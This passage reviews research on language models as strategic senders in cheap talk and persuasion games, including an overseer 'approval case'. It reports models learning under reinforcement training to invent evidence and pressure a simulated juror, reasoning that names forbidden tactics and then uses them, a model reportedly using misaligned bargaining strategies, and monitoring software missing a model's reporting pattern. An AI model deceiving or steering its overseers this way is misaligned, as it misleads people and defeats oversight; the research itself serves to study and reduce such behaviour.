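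Such a message may not be a lie. By Sobel's definition, "0.62" is false if it means that the state is 0.62, but if it means "choose 0.62", it accurately reports the model's preferred choice. The prompts asked only for a message, and a bare number could mean either.

The researchers also varied the prompt. One version told the model to maximise its own payoff, one stressed honesty, and one did neither. They describe the effect of this wording as negligible.

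These results don't show that models stay candid when candour lowers their payoff. The fitted receiver learns whatever rule a model follows, much as if the model had committed to that rule, and a sender with a fixed upward bias would choose to commit to full disclosure. The prompts didn't describe this kind of receiver, so the models may have been candid for some other reason, but candour also gave them the highest payoff. The researchers say the next step is to test models where vagueness gives a higher payoff. The approval case would be one such test.

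### What models can do when asked

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model that equilibrium messages name intervals and gave it the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. They then searched each message for a correct interval. In a control, they gave the model a number two higher, which no equilibrium can have.

| Model | Named a correct interval when given the right number | Named a correct interval when given an impossible number |
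|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The ranges cover the four biases above zero. Only the reasoning models could do the task. In the control, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the number it was given and named the true intervals, which suggests it had worked them out. GPT-5.5 tended to reply with only a label, such as "Interval 9". It may have calculated the intervals in the main test or applied a formula that it would apply to any number. The formula is standard, so the models have probably seen it in training.

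Using the intervals raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, as one would expect with this receiver. The reasoning models usually identified the conflict of interest when the researchers asked them, outside the game, which action each side would prefer. They got both answers right 41 times out of 45. Yet none of them used the intervals without the hint.

The planned analysis missed this ability because of two faults in its software. The software read only the first number in each message, so it recorded "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. Its formula for counting intervals also could not find more than two. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right intervals in 80% of its messages, but the software counted two intervals instead of seven and gave a score of 0.17. The corrected software counts six intervals and gives a score of 0.54.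 The researchers discovered the problem by scoring the text of the messages directly. An overseer who relies on software to monitor an AI's reports could miss a pattern in the same way.

Reasoning models can also solve persuasion problems. *Information Bargaining* gave five models 62 bargaining and persuasion tasks with known solutions, and told them to be rational and self-interested. The answers of the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the solutions at 0.89 and 0.85. For the three ordinary chat models, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.49.

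The study then had o3 play both sides of a repeated persuasion game. When the same side always made the proposals, that side averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67, and the other side got almost nothing. This resembles the approval case, where the overseer gains nothing from the AI's best test. When the two sides took turns, the side that made the final proposal averaged 0.49. There were only 12 games of each kind, but the results suggest that an overseer does better if they can make a counter-offer instead of only accepting or ignoring the AI's reporting rule.

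Models can also search for persuasive wording. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) study a sender who chooses both a signal of the usual kind and a *framing*, a text that stays the same whatever the state is, such as an advertising slogan. A framing carries no evidence about the state, but it may still change the receiver's prior.

Suppose a reassuring introduction raises the overseer's prior in the approval case from 0.3 to 0.35, although only 30% of requests are safe. The AI can then pass 54% of the unsafe requests instead of 43%, and the overseer still approves every request that passes. Approvals rise from 60 to about 68 per 100 requests, and only 44% of the approved requests are safe.

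The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write a slogan and product description for a fictional clothing brand. GPT-5.2 estimated what the target customers would believe after reading the text, and ordinary software calculated the best way to use discounts as a signal. Another check lowered the score of texts that made unsound claims. The writing model then received its score and tried again. Both models wrote texts that scored higher than their starting text, which came from a real brand.

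To check the estimated beliefs, the researchers showed the original text to 55 people and asked them to compare how likely different product types were. GPT-5.2's estimate was close to the beliefs their answers implied. But only a model judged the improved texts, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on people.

### Games made from human debates

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds persuasion games from four collections of human arguments, including posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and debates from debate.org. In each of 475 test games, a sender model argues for a claim. The receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, then chooses a stance from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). The sender's gain is the rise in this number.

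| Sender | Average gain from one message | Average gain over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasive ability grows with model size. The comparison between the two Llama models only weakly supports this, because the larger one has almost nine times as many parameters but gained only 0.02 more over three rounds. Differences in training may matter more than size. All of these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

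Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, the sender in these games doesn't announce a reporting rule, so the receiver has to guess why it chose its arguments. The size of the gains suggests that the receivers guessed badly. Suppose a receiver rounds its probability that the claim is true to the nearest stance on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). If its prior was accurate and it applied Bayes' rule to a known signal, no sender could raise its average stance by more than one point. The receiver's average belief would equal its prior, and rounding could put the average stance at most half a point above that and the stance on the prior alone at most half a point below it.

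DeepSeek-R1 exceeded this limit with a gain of 1.27, and its gain was 1.81 with Mistral 7B as the receiver. Either these receivers gave one-sided arguments too much weight, or they started out too sceptical of the claims.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to check whether a language model was a sensible stand-in for a human receiver. The participants read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, and assessed the receiver's decisions. Their answers indicated that the receiver's decisions tended to shift in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But the participants were judging Llama's reactions, so the check doesn't show how much DeepSeek-R1 would have influenced them.

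Two results fit the theory more closely. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium or high confidence in the claim. Similarly, an AI in the approval case can steer an overseer most on requests the overseer would only narrowly refuse. The stronger models also varied their messages more from round to round. Cheng and You take this as a sign of strategic disclosure, although a model might vary its messages only to avoid repetition.

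### What training to persuade rewards

Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the receiver towards the claim. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of Llama 3.1 8B without this training, but its gain from a single message barely changed. The training also helped against receivers the model hadn't practised on, such as Mistral 7B, where the gain over three rounds rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with the better of two training methods.

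The sender gets a reward of this kind for any change of stance, whether it uses good evidence or invented facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from such a reward. Their main game closely resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example. It uses records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The sender plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. The receiver, a larger model, plays a juror and states a probability of conviction after each of three rounds.

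The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and rewarded them almost entirely for the rise in this probability. In one version of the game, the juror's probability started at 0.1. Before training, the models raised it by 0.49 and 0.37 on average. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86.

Much of what the models learned was dishonest. Against this juror, they went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. Nearly every game contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% of games against a juror who started at 0.5. The models also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Neither the prompts nor the reward specified any of this behavior. Invented claims also increased in two games that the researchers hadn't used in training, one about selling a house and one about giving nutrition advice.

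Bayes plausibility helps explain why the reward had this effect. It implies that a prosecutor can earn a reward on average only from a juror who updates incorrectly or whose prior is too low. Good evidence can correct a low prior, which may account for some of the rise. But a prosecutor can earn the same reward by inventing evidence that the juror believes.

The researchers analysed 8,800 conversations to see which strategies went with success, adjusting for the strength of each case. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressuring the juror were among the strategies most closely associated with a high final probability. Some honest strategies, such as appeals to logic, also did well. The training therefore didn't specifically favour dishonesty, but it did nothing to discourage it.

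Some of the invented claims were not deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their own inventions were true, the models sometimes answered yes. They made this mistake more often as training went on and when the question came in the middle of the trial. So training a model to persuade may make it worse at telling evidence from invention, as well as more likely to invent claims deliberately.

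The researchers tried several remedies:

- They gave the models definitions of honest and dishonest strategies, and in some runs also trained them on honest examples first. This reduced the number of dishonest strategies at the start, but the models quickly returned to them once training for persuasion began. In some cases, a model's written reasoning listed the forbidden strategies and its answer then used them.
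- They taught the models to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many dishonest strategies as before.
- They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each dishonest strategy that a judging model found. This cut the number of dishonest strategies by more than half. However, the models' effect on the juror grew by only about a quarter, compared with about 75% and 130% without the penalty.

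Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, worked best. It reduced dishonest strategies by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, while the models' effect on the juror still grew by 31% and 49%. The penalties were better at stopping pressure than distortion. One weakness is that the same model served as the juror and as the judge of dishonesty, so a claim that misled it as juror might also have gone undetected when it was the judge.

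These were small models, and their training rewarded only persuasion. Larger commercial models can behave similarly without such training. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers.

### When the receiver keeps up

In both training experiments, the receiver stayed the same while the sender improved. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study the opposite extreme, in which the receiver always knows the sender's current rule and responds to it as well as possible. Their sender is a simple learning program, not a language model. It keeps an estimate of the reward from each message in each state, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another.

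When the two sides have the same goal, the program learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling. If it happens to send one message slightly more often in a low state, the receiver responds to that message with a slightly lower action. That action suits the low state, so the program learns to send the message there even more often. In simulations with 21 possible states, the program always achieved at least 98% of the benefit of full revelation.

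When the program prefers higher actions than the receiver does, it never settles on a rule. Calvano and colleagues prove that it can't settle into any equilibrium of the cheap talk game unless its bias is very small. In their simulations, it lumps the highest states together, and in each lower state it learns to use the message for a slightly higher one. The receiver adjusts to the new meanings, and the program moves up again. The message for the lowest state eventually falls out of use and loses its meaning, so the program starts using it for states near the middle.

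This is the same spiral of exaggeration and discounting that rules out exact reports in Crawford and Sobel's model. In these simulations, though, the spiral never ends and the messages stay informative, because the receiver always knows what each one currently means. Both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium.

An overseer may not learn that quickly. An overseer who still read the AI's messages with last month's meanings would choose actions that were too high, and the AI would have steered them. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would also become less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender, but they leave this for later work.

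The program can't learn the kind of persuasion that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe either. It tries one message at a time, and the receiver can't see that it is experimenting, so the program never learns that a stricter rule would make its good news more believable.

### Measuring what models leave out

Few tests of model honesty measure whether a model misleads by omission or with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 tests of deception in language models. All 50 cover false statements, but only nine cover omission. Three touch on true but misleading statements, and none makes them its main subject.

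Shi and colleagues explain that omission is hard to measure because someone has to decide what the model should have said. Misleading truths are even harder to measure because someone has to judge what a reader would infer from them. One of the three tests that touch on the problem measures whether a model accepts a user's one-sided account. Shi and colleagues recommend adding a second version to existing tests of factual accuracy to check whether the model reports all the relevant facts.

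The cheap talk experiment gave the models only one fact to report, so it couldn't measure how they choose which facts to report. The Old Bailey games do allow that choice, but Wei and colleagues' list of 11 dishonest strategies doesn't include omission. A penalty based on that list could therefore teach a model to stop inventing evidence and rely more on leaving out whatever helps the defendant. Because each game comes with a complete list of the evidence, researchers could test this by counting how often the prosecutor mentions items that favour the defendant before and after training.
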